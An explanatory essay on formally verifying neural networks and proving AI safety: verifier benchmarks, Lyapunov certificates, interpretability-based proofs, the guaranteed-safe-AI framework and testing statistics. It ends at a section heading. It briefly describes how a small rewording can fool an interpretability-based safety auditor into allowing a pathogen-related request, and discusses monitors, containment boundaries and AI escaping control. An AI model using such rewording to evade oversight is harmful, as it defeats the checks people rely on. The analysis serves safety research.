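Bengio's gate, LeCun's guardrails and Nayebi's deference reward all run on trained networks, so any guarantee about them depends on what those networks compute. Testing shows only what a network does on the inputs engineers try. In neural network verification, an engineer specifies a set of inputs and a condition on the output. The verifier then proves that the condition holds for every input in the set, finds an input that breaks it (a counterexample), or runs out of time.

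### A network with two units

Many networks consist of weighted sums and a simple function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Take the network

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),\qquad -1\le x\le 1$$

and suppose that an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, passes the range through the network one operation at a time. Since x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−x). Adding the two upper limits gives y ≤ 2, which is too loose to prove the claim. The true maximum is 1 because x and −x cannot both be positive, but interval arithmetic does not account for this because it bounds each unit separately.

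Splitting on the sign of x fixes this. If x is positive or zero, the second unit outputs zero and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit outputs zero and y = −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the maximum is 1.

With n such units, each with its own input, there are 2ⁿ combinations of signs. A network that only adds the units up is still easy to verify, because the verifier can bound each one separately. But later layers can mix the units so that the verifier may have to check every combination. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. So no algorithm can be fast on every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

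Verification usually takes less work than the worst case, though. Katz and colleagues verified 45 prototype networks that advise drones on how to avoid other aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of cases, but their program split a ReLU into cases only when it had to, and many ReLUs were irrelevant to the proof. They proved, for example, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

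Newer verifiers put off the splitting by using better bounds. On the range from −1 to 1, a straight line lies above each unit:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\le\frac{1+x}{2},\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\le\frac{1-x}{2}$$

Adding the two lines gives y ≤ 1 without splitting into cases, because the x terms cancel. Bound propagation carries lines like these through all the layers. In a larger network the bounds loosen, so the verifier picks a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, splits the problem into those two cases and computes new bounds for each. It drops any case that the bounds prove safe and keeps splitting the rest. This procedure is called branch and bound. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, says that methods based on bounds can make "stupid mistakes" by overestimating the range of outputs, but that they work well in practice.

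### What the best verifiers can do

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 verifiers did on the same questions in July 2026. The main track had 3,373 questions about networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound, answered 3,164 of the questions (94 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

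| Network | Parameters | Property | Answered by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | Right advice over ranges of distance, speed and angle | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label if each pixel changes by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label under small pixel changes | 36 of 45 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Same label under small pixel changes | 177 of 200 |
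| Indoor object classifiers | 0.5–7.4 million | Same label after a tiny camera movement | 99 of 100 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label when one, some or all pixels change slightly | 18 of 18 |

Progress since 2017 has been fast. Some of the aircraft questions originally took days, and a few never finished. Three of the 2026 verifiers answered all 186 questions with a limit of about two minutes per question.

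The 94 per cent figure depends on which questions the organisers included. Nearly a third of them came from one benchmark with networks of about 4,000 parameters, and without it the figure is 91 per cent. The figure also counts counterexamples as answers. All 36 answers on traffic signs were counterexamples, so no verifier proved any of those classifiers safe on any question. On the other hand, most time limits were a few minutes or less, while a company that wanted to approve a robot could spend weeks on one proof.

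Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which gave one. A verifier called ACT proved all 200 vision-transformer properties, far more than any other, but made ten such errors elsewhere. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check, which would show whether results like ACT's are correct. Many verifiers also treat the network as computing with exact real numbers, but the computer running it rounds them, so a proof may not hold in practice.

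### Larger networks and harder properties

Some world models are small enough that size alone does not rule out verifying them. LeWM, the small JEPA, has 15 million parameters, about a ninth as many as VGG-16. The largest open-weight language models reached about a trillion parameters in 2025, some 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. Planning makes verification harder, because a planner runs its world model many times in a row and the bounds loosen at every step.

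The properties being checked are a bigger problem. Most of the image questions concern local robustness, meaning whether the label of one picture stays the same when every pixel changes by a tiny amount. The tests of indoor classifiers come closer to what a robot needs, but they cover camera movements of only about a hundredth of a millimetre, while the hospital robot moves two metres at a step.

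Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but those networks are less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, ordinary networks label more than 95 per cent of images correctly. The competition's organisers trained two networks to withstand pixel changes of 8/255. These labelled about 57 per cent of images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify the correct label for only about 35 per cent.

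In the example of the child behind the linen trolley, the hospital would want a proof that the robot's encoder maps a corridor with a child in it and an empty corridor to different latent states. A verifier needs a formula that defines the set of inputs. This is easy to write for the aircraft networks, whose five inputs are quantities like distance and angle, but nobody can write a formula over pixels that defines every picture with a child in it.

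One way around this is to add a second network that generates the images fed to the first. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a generator takes the distance to a car and four numbers that vary the scene, and produces a camera image, from which another network estimates the distance. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs and checks that the estimate stays close to the true distance. α,β-CROWN resolved 20 of the benchmark's 21 cases. A hospital could try the same with a generator that produces images of children behind trolleys, but the proof would cover only the images it can generate.

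Engineers can also verify a small network that screens the inputs or outputs of a large one, as the 4,000-parameter networks do for text. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small classifier uses them to decide, for instance, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The verifier checks whether the classifier gives the right answer for every set of 30 numbers in a box around the sentence and its rewordings. It found counterexamples in 662 of 1,080 cases. A proof would cover only the classifier, and a new rewording could fall outside the box.

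### Certificates for learned controllers

A robot acts again and again, so a proof about a single output is not enough. Control engineers have long used Lyapunov functions to show that a system will settle at its target. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to every state x. It is zero at the target x\*, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step:

$$V(x^*)=0,\qquad V(x)>0\ \text{ and }\ V\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big)<V(x)\ \text{ for } x\neq x^*$$

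Here π is the controller and f gives the next state. Suppose the hospital robot has drifted 0.8 metres from the middle of the corridor and its controller halves the distance at each step. With V equal to the distance squared, V goes from 0.64 to 0.16 to 0.04. If V and f are continuous and the conditions hold throughout a bounded region V < c, a robot that starts in the region never leaves it and ends up at the target. Engineers can prove this by checking one step from every state in the region, without simulating any journeys.

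For complicated systems, a suitable V is too hard to guess, so researchers train a network to serve as V, often together with the controller. They then use a verifier to search for any state where V fails to fall. How the training went doesn't matter, because the verifier checks the trained network. Engineers can use the same method to check learned versions of the barrier functions that keep a robot away from people.

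Ladner and colleagues include two benchmarks of this kind. One concerns a simulated drone that flies in a vertical plane and has six state variables. Its verification problem has only 275 parameters, yet just two of the verifiers could prove anything about it. Both proved that V falls in 68 of the 80 regions and found states in the other 12 where it doesn't. The other benchmark has safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables, and requires each certificate to hold in the whole state space. α,β-CROWN proved six of the 12 certificates and refuted the other six, so a trained certificate may look right and still be wrong.

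These are benchmark problems, not the limit of what researchers have verified. But verification quickly gets harder as the number of dimensions grows. LeWM's latent state has 192 numbers, and splitting each number's range in half once would produce about 6 × 10⁵⁷ boxes. Good bounds can make most of these splits unnecessary, though how many depends on the network.

The drone's dynamics are also modeled by a neural network that approximates the real equations, so the proof is about the approximation. Extending such a result to a real drone requires a proven limit on how far the network's predictions can differ from the drone's actual motion.

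LeCun's planner doesn't fit this method well, because a Lyapunov proof needs a controller that a verifier can analyse as a formula. A planner like the one in the DINO-WM tests draws 9,000 random plans before it acts. Engineers would probably do better to verify the safety filter that checks the planner's choice, or the network that acts in LeCun's reactive mode.

### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

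A verifier normally treats a network as a very long formula. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its answers, might make proofs shorter by explaining what the formula does. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on small one-layer transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. It found that the network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies the number that gets the most attention.

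They used this explanation to prove lower limits on accuracy. Where it didn't account for part of the network, the proof assumed that this part did as much damage as it could. The averages over 151 trained networks were:

| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Treat the network's three main paths separately | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
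| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

The middle proof is a very good tradeoff, since it takes about four million times less work than trying every input and loses less than five points. The shortest proof loses much more because the explanation is not quite complete. The unexplained parts hardly affect the network in practice, but a proof has to allow for all of them pushing the answer in the same wrong direction. Gross and colleagues found that this allowance grows as it passes from one component to the next, which is discouraging for networks with dozens of layers.

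Later work has handled larger networks by proving less about them. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) searched standard vision models for circuits, small parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour. They ran each circuit alongside the full network and used the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that the two outputs stayed close throughout a region of inputs. They found that circuits chosen by ordinary sampling could stop matching the network after a tiny change to the input.

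*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Earlier researchers had identified two of its attention heads (components that give some words more weight than others) as doing the same job, detecting repeated names. Zhang and colleagues tried to certify that each head keeps giving the most weight to the same word when the numbers representing the text change by up to 0.0005. They succeeded on all 60 test prompts for one head but on only one prompt for the other. Inspecting single inputs had not revealed this difference.

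The changes are tiny, however. Even ranges two to four times as wide reach only 3 to 7 per cent of the way to swapping a word for its nearest neighbour. The results for deeper layers also rely on an error estimate from samples, plus a safety margin, so they are not complete proofs.

Researchers often read a language model through a simpler stand-in network whose features have readable labels. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) considers how these features can change when whole words in the input change. In one example, a safety auditor sees features about cultivating a pathogen and blocks the request. After a small rewording, the main features are about workplace culture, and the auditor allows the request.

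Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far the stand-ins can differ from GPT-2, one layer at a time. Training a stand-in with verification in mind cut the proven limit by about 90 per cent at one layer. Even so, only two or three of that stand-in's 20 strongest features provably survive rewording, partly because GPT-2 itself changes its predicted next word in 21 per cent of cases when someone replaces a single word with a synonym.

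Verifiers cannot yet handle all of GPT-2 in one proof. Ladner and Althoff propose verifying it one layer at a time, by proving that each layer's outputs fall inside the box of inputs for which the next layer has already been verified. At the layer they report in most detail, this box is still about five times too small.

### Does undecidability rule out a proof of safety?

Some researchers argue that nobody can prove an advanced AI safe, because there are basic limits on what programs can determine about other programs. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it halts. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning one that some programs have and others lack.

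In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied the idea to containing a superintelligence. For any harmless program P, one can write a new program that runs P and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when P halts, so a perfect detector of harmful programs would also solve Turing's halting problem, which no program can do.

The mathematics is correct, but the argument applies only to a detector that must work on every program. A designer has to prove something about only one program, and can choose one that makes the proof possible. No method can tell for every program whether it halts, but anyone can see that a program that counts down from ten does. A hospital can use the same approach and reject every control program that comes without a proof. No theorem rules this out, though it would mean rejecting some safe programs.

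The argument also assumes programs that can run forever with unlimited memory. A network like the ones in the competition stops after a fixed number of steps. In principle, someone could check its output for every possible input, so its properties are decidable. Checking them can still take far too much computation, and the NP-completeness result concerns this difficulty.

These replies get weaker if the AI writes and runs new programs or rewrites itself, because the designer no longer chooses what needs checking. The designer could require a proof for each new program, but the AI may then be unable to use some of its best ideas. A verifiable program might also be less capable. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, networks that even interval arithmetic can bound well can approximate the same functions as other networks. This is only partly reassuring, because the known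 construction probably needs a network that grows exponentially. The accuracy of the verifiable image classifiers suggests that today a designer may have to give up a lot of capability, though undecidability doesn't determine how much.

### The theorem about safe and trusted AGI

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, avoid the assumption about arbitrary programs, since their theorem applies to any single AI system that a designer might choose. It depends on strict definitions:

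- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may always answer "don't know".
- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can be all three. In the simplest version, a system A judges whether programs always halt, and someone writes a program G that consults A about G itself:

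1. If A answers that G halts, G runs for ever. The answer would be false, so a safe A never gives it.
2. If A gives any other answer, G stops immediately. So if A is safe, G halts.
3. People who trust A know that it is safe, so they can follow these steps and prove that G halts.
4. A can't say so, which means that humans can solve a problem that A cannot.

Training a better system A′ that can handle G doesn't help, because someone can write a new program that consults A′. Allowing some errors doesn't help much either, since Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for systems that only have to give roughly accurate probabilities. A version of the theorem with a time limit applies to finite problems too. For any number of steps T, there is a program with a short proof that it won't halt within T steps, but a safe system needs nearly T steps to reach that answer.

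The theorem depends mostly on the word "every" in the definition of AGI. Failing on a single program that refers to the system is enough to disqualify it, however well it does at everything else. People fail similar tests. If a nurse has to predict whether a program will halt, and the program is written to do the opposite of what she predicts, she can't answer correctly, though a colleague watching her might. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that humans reason better than AI, and they accept that a safe and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

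The theorem does not rule out a safe and trusted system with human-level capability in the usual sense, which covers most tasks but not all. Such a system could answer "don't know" about G without harming anyone. The theorem's definition of safety also covers only false claims, so a robot that never says anything false counts as safe even if it runs into a child.

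## Proving safety relative to a model of the world

To prove that a robot will not run into a child in a corridor, engineers have to verify the robot's networks and also describe the corridor, the people in it and the robot's brakes mathematically. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) puts such a description at the centre of its approach to AI safety. Bengio, Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark are among the paper's 17 authors.

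### A model, a specification and a verifier

By their definition, a guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which rests on three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, ideally with risk limits that the public has helped to set.
- The verifier establishes how far the system meets the specification in that world model.

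This world model need not be the one the robot plans with. It has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where engineers are unsure what will happen, it should allow for too much instead of too little. For each state and action, it can therefore return a whole set of probability distributions. An engineer may know how often a brake fails, but nobody knows how likely it is that a child is standing behind a particular trolley. The model can give a probability for the brake and leave the child open, and the verifier then has to consider both cases. If 𝓜 is the set of all distributions over futures that the model allows, a proven guarantee has the form

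$$\max_{P\in\mathcal M}\;P(\text{the robot breaks the specification})\le p$$

The limit p holds for the worst distribution in the set, so nobody has to guess the odds that a child is there.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions hidden in the training data | None | None |
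| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Impressions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Plain language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for a few limited properties | Test templates with random variations |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic in which neural networks define some of the terms | Automated search for failures, from outside |
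| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal rules built from AI-written parts that people have audited | The same search, using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties | Inference that would cover every case if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything people want, in every context | The same, starting with the likeliest failures |
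| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what is still unchecked |
| 9 | | | Proven upper limit on the chance of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to follow |

Engineers can mix levels within one system, for example by using a stricter model for the sensors than for the people in the corridor. A JEPA fits the description of a level 1 world model. The rule "a moving robot must not touch a person" is at level 4 if a network decides what counts as a person.

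Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, but their definition also admits estimates that are only certain to become correct as computing time grows without limit. Stopping such a verifier after an hour gives an estimate with no known bound on its error. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), the plan for a British research programme based on Dalrymple's ideas, aimed for levels 7 to 9 and accepted estimates of this kind if the method also actively searched for failures.

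Broad specifications are hard to write even when everyone agrees on the aim. An appendix to the 2024 paper proposes that an event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better one. Suppose the robot waits for a child to pass and a patient's lunch arrives 20 minutes late. Under this definition, whether the robot harmed the patient depends on what the hospital treats as the default. Somebody also has to score every outcome that could follow from a late lunch.

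### One action of the hospital robot

Suppose the robot is about to pass a linen trolley parked against the wall. The verifier does not need to understand how the planner works, because it checks only the plan:

1. The planner proposes to pass the trolley at two metres per second.
2. The verifier looks up what the world model allows. Someone may be behind the trolley and may step out at any moment, at up to two metres per second. The robot's path is one metre from the trolley. The robot detects people as soon as they step out, and then brakes at one metre per second squared.
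3. The specification requires that the robot never touch a person while it is moving.
4. The verifier calculates that a person could reach the robot's path in half a second, while the robot needs two seconds to stop. It rejects the plan.
5. The planner proposes to pass at half a metre per second. The robot can now stop in half a second, just in time whatever the person does, so the verifier issues a certificate.
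6. A small trusted program checks the certificate, and the robot sets off.
7. A monitor compares the robot's actual motion with the model. If they differ, a backup controller brings the robot to a halt.

The certificate covers the case of a child who has not appeared on any camera. The robot's encoder may have left her out of the latent state, but the verifier's model allows for a person behind every trolley.

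If the hospital wants to allow for a child running at five metres per second, the robot has to slow to 0.2 metres per second at every trolley.

### What the guarantee is worth

Suppose the model also includes a one-in-a-billion chance that the brakes fail during a pass. The certificate then guarantees that, in the model, the chance of the moving robot touching someone is at most one in a billion.

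The real floor may be wet. If the brakes slow the robot at only half the expected rate, it needs a full second to stop, and it is still moving when the child reaches it after half a second. The proof contains no mistake, but one of its assumptions was false. The risk in the real corridor therefore has two parts:

$$P(\text{collision})\le p+q$$

Suppose a proof shows that the chance of a collision on a journey is at most p if the model is right, and the chance that the model is wrong about that journey is q. The total chance of a collision is then at most p + q. If p is one in a billion and q is one in a thousand, this limit is 0.001000001. Making p a thousand times smaller would lower the limit by about a millionth of its value, while halving q would lower it by almost half.

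Small chances of error add up over many steps. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model with at most a chance ε of being wrong at each of n steps. A plan that is provably safe in the model is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and there are 1,000 steps, the plan is safe with probability at least about 99.9 per cent, which leaves at most about the one-in-a-thousand risk above.

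The sum is an upper bound on the risk, which may be much lower. For example, a wet floor does no harm if nobody steps out. If only one model error in a hundred led to a collision, the risk would be about one in 100,000. But engineers would need evidence for that figure, which the proof cannot provide. They have to estimate q from tests and operating experience, which also have limits.

Model exploitation can also increase q, because a planner that keeps proposing plans until one passes is more likely to end up with a plan that the verifier's model gets wrong.

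### Missing rules and missing data

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that strong proofs about the physical world cannot be obtained in the near term for the AI threats that matter most. Dickson knows of no engineered system with a strong proof about what it will do in the physical world. Engineers verified software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021, but their proof covered faults in the code, not the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even perfect code would leave most of that risk.

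Biology is much harder to model than a landing. One proposed use of guaranteed safe AI is to screen DNA sequences for danger before a machine makes them. Dickson thinks that precisely predicting what a new virus does would require simulating a whole human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. We also lack the starting data for a whole-body simulation, since a map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

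Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replied that a model can be true without being exact. For some proofs, it may be enough for the model to show that a temperature is below 50 degrees. To screen a virus, Ammann would check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. This would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it would not require simulating a human body.

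This is a good reply where someone knows a reliable limit that still allows the system to do useful work. The trolley example depends on such a limit, because its model sets a maximum speed for a child without predicting her movements. Nobody has such a limit for harm that passes through people's beliefs and choices. A model that allowed for every possible reaction to a sentence would rule out everything a chatbot could say. Ammann accepts that the approach does not suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and suggests power grids and supply chains instead. Such uses include plenty of valuable work, but far less than a system with human-level capability would do.

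Steve Omohundro, another co-author, replied to Dickson that engineers can choose to build things whose safety they can prove. An untrusted AI could supply a design together with a proof, and a simple trusted program would check the proof before anyone used the design. For DNA machines, Omohundro would have a biosafety board judge which sequences are safe and limit the machine to the board's approved list. The proof would then have to show only that nobody can make the machine produce anything else, which is much easier than predicting harm.

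Omohundro also argued that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary experience, so the missing rules are less of a problem than Dickson thinks. Another participant answered that engineers rarely derive their models from those laws, and that someone who knew only the laws and had never seen water freeze could not work out how it freezes under pressure. So engineers take the braking rate in the robot's model from measurements, which can become outdated when someone mops the floor.

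Some harms also happen outside the system the engineers modelled. A commenter on Dickson's essay pointed out that a program can carry a proof that it will never run two motors in opposite directions, but not a proof that its ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database, unless the model includes that database and its bug. Omohundro's approach works best where engineers control both the machine and the ways it can affect anything else.

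Omohundro expected AI to reach the level of a doctoral student in theorem proving by 2026. AI has since gone well beyond that level in mathematics, which makes proofs easier to find. This progress helps much less with establishing facts about the world, such as how fast children run in hospitals or when a floor is wet.

### Whether the difficulty only moves

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, made a more general objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people worked directly on a list of dangers and the reasons each one would or would not arise.

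Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. They add that an AI can be seriously dangerous only if it can make complicated plans that work, which suggests that accurate enough models are possible. The second argument is weaker, because an AI may have an accurate model that no verifier can analyse, and the tray robot can hurt a child without an accurate model of anything.

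Hatfield-Dodds is right that the difficulty moves, but in the corridor it moves to assumptions that are easier to check. Hospital staff can check whether "nobody steps out faster than two metres per second" is true, and argue about it, without knowing any machine learning, which they cannot do with a network's weights. The list of dangers that Hatfield-Dodds asks for also makes up much of the verifier's model. The proof then adds a check that the plan copes with every combination of events on the list, which people do badly by hand. For a specification like "do no harm", the difficulty moves into a definition that nobody knows how to write, and a proof helps very little.

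The usual way to handle errors in the model is to monitor its predictions while the system runs and switch to the backup controller when they are inaccurate. Ammann adds that the verifier then has to prove only that the backup can still take over safely within the next step or two, so the model has to be accurate for a few seconds instead of a whole day.

A monitor helps if it can detect the error before the danger arises. The robot could tap its brakes at the start of each corridor and learn that the floor is wet, but it could not learn in advance that this child runs faster than the model allows. Relying on a monitor also concedes part of Hatfield-Dodds's point, because a complete guarantee would not need one.

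### When the planner and the verifier share a model

Objective-driven AI looks well suited to this framework. It already contains a world model and a written objective, so a verifier could run a proposed plan through the same world model and check the result against the same guardrails. This would take little compute, and it would catch search failures and unsafe actions in LeCun's reactive mode, which skips the cost function.

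The verifier would only confirm that the planner correctly minimised its objective under its world model, so it would not catch mistakes in either one. If the encoder leaves out a child in plain view of the camera, the planner chooses a plan that runs into her, and a verifier with the same encoder approves it. If the guardrail covers people on foot but leaves out people in wheelchairs, a specification copied from it leaves them out too.

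Independent errors can make it much rarer for both models to miss the same hazard. Suppose the planner's model and the verifier's each miss a hazard once in 1,000 journeys. If the misses are independent, both models miss the same hazard once in a million journeys. If a tenth of the misses have a common cause, such as a gap in the video used to train both models, both miss the same hazard about once in 10,000 journeys, a hundred times as often.

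*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) measured this effect in a simulated power grid where some of the operator's records contained accidental mistakes. A safety check that relied on the same records as the AI agent approved 42 per cent of unsafe requests, while one that added separate meter readings and a small trial step approved 12 per cent. The second check still let some through partly because the records of where the meters were contained the same mistakes. Xia also cites older experiments in which separately written versions of a program failed together more often than chance would predict, so hiring a second team is not enough.

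Wang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about using a world model to evaluate another system. The evaluation counts as evidence only if the world model is independent enough of the system and simulates cases that cover the conditions of real use.

For the hospital robot, the verifier could use a separate range sensor and limits on speed and braking that the hospital's engineers have measured. People who did not write the planner's objective could write the specification. The verifier's model could be much cruder than the planner's, because it only has to determine where people might be, not predict what they will do. This fits the earlier maze experiment, in which a small separate safety encoder worked far better than the planner's latent state.

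A second model helps less if it and the planner both depend on the same dirty camera. It also needs to be able to veto the planner's actions. If engineers average the two predictions, or follow the planner whenever the two disagree, a confident mistake by the planner can still get through. If the second model is much too cautious, staff may start to override it.

### What researchers have verified so far

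Several recent projects produce useful proofs by keeping the model of the world small. *SafeInferCom* (2026) uses a formal validator to check a robot's task plans while an AI model is still generating them. The validator has an exact description of what each action requires and changes, so it can reject a plan that breaks a written rule. It cannot detect when that description is incomplete or when the robot's camera gives wrong information about the room.

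*Containment Verification* (2026) proves properties of the software boundary around an AI. The proof holds for any action the AI sends to the boundary, so nobody has to analyse the AI itself. It assumes that the events in the model of the boundary match what happens outside it.

For systems that act on camera images, the verifier again needs an image generator to stand in for the camera. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) trained a network to generate an image for each state and tested the method on four control benchmarks. A model that produces only one image per state does not cover changes in lighting.

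Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, added a few inputs that represent physical conditions such as lighting, and the verifier covers their whole range. Their main test was a simulated car that must stop before reaching a stationary obstacle. Twenty times a second, one network uses a 32-by-32-pixel image to estimate the distance to the obstacle, and another sets the brakes. The state consists of the distance, up to 60 metres, and the car's speed, up to 30 metres per second. The researchers divided the possible starting states into 10,000 cells.

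| Stand-in for the camera | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier greyscale image generator | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New colour world model | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

This is real progress over the previous best method, which left 3,868 of the greyscale cells undecided. The researchers had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided colour cells, and they estimate that the whole colour problem would take about 3,600 hours on one graphics processor. Most of the failures would happen with any controller. At 30 metres per second, the car needs about 57 metres to stop even with full braking, and no controller could stop it in time from nearly a third of the grid.

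Akinwande and colleagues trained their world model on pictures from a driving simulator, and no proof shows that it matches what a real camera would produce. They also had to choose between accuracy and ease of proof. The most accurate distance network was wrong by 17 centimetres on average, compared with 38 for a simpler one. In about ten GPU-hours, the verifier could prove 10 cells safe with the accurate network and 120 with the simpler one.

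*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a verifiable model of their surroundings as they go, but it is a research agenda, not a working system. The braking test gives an idea of how far current methods are from that goal. A moving child would add at least two numbers to the state, her position and her speed. Dividing each of these into 100 steps as well would produce 100 million cells, and the proof would take about ten million GPU-hours if each cell needed as much GPU time as in the greyscale case.

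## What testing and operating records can show

A proof about the hospital robot holds only if the verifier's model of the corridor is right, and engineers have to use tests and experience to estimate the chance that the model is wrong. LeCun gives experience a much larger role. He expects people to make AI safe as they made aircraft safe, by using it, finding out what goes wrong and fixing it. In a statement collected in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, he compared worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI today with worrying about turbojet safety in 1920, before anyone had built a turbojet.

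### What worked for aircraft

The Comet was the first jet airliner in service. In 1954, two Comets broke up in the air, killing all 56 people on board. Investigators put a Comet fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it to simulate flights, until the metal cracked from fatigue. Manufacturers designed later airliners to withstand this fatigue.

Learning of this kind needs failures that:

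- are survivable (the crashes killed everyone on board, but airlines could still ground the fleet and investigators could still work)
- happen often enough to learn from (the flaw appeared within two years of the first passenger flights)
- resemble later failures (metal in the next airliner cracks for the same reasons as in the last one).

Somebody also has to notice the failure, which is easy when an aircraft crashes, and the test has to reproduce what happens in service. The fuselage cracked in the tank much as it had in the air, and being watched by investigators could not have kept it from cracking.

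A tray robot that bumps into trolleys meets all these conditions, but a system that escaped its operators' control might not meet even the first, because nobody could take it out of service.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the robot has a probability p of hitting someone on each delivery. The chance that it makes n independent deliveries without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the collision rate is the value of p for which this chance is only 5 per cent:

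$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 deliveries without a collision, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that the collision rate is below 0.3 per cent. At 20 deliveries a day, a rate of 0.3 per cent would still mean a collision about every 17 days. Today's JEPA planners fail so often that engineers can learn a good deal from a few dozen trials, but the number of trials needed becomes a serious obstacle once failures are rare.

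Aircraft engineers aim for at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. To show this by testing alone, they would need three billion hours without a failure, which would take one machine about 340,000 years, or 10,000 machines about 34 years. If one failure occurred, they would need about 4.7 billion hours in total.

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made the classic statement of this problem for software that people's lives depend on. They examined a statistical version of LeCun's idea, in which engineers fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures, and found that it also needed far too much testing. Running several separately written programs side by side did not solve the problem either, because no feasible test can show that such programs fail independently.

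Even so, airliners have very good safety records. Besides testing, their engineers use backup systems, mathematical analysis and strict rules for writing software, so aviation is a precedent for combining iteration with other evidence.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research institute, applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. To estimate the cars' death rate to within 20 per cent, the company would have to drive them 8.8 billion miles.

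These figures hold only if the test miles resemble later use and the system stays the same. A software update changes the system, so strictly speaking the count of test miles starts again unless engineers can show that the old results still apply.

### Two counts of Waymo's crashes

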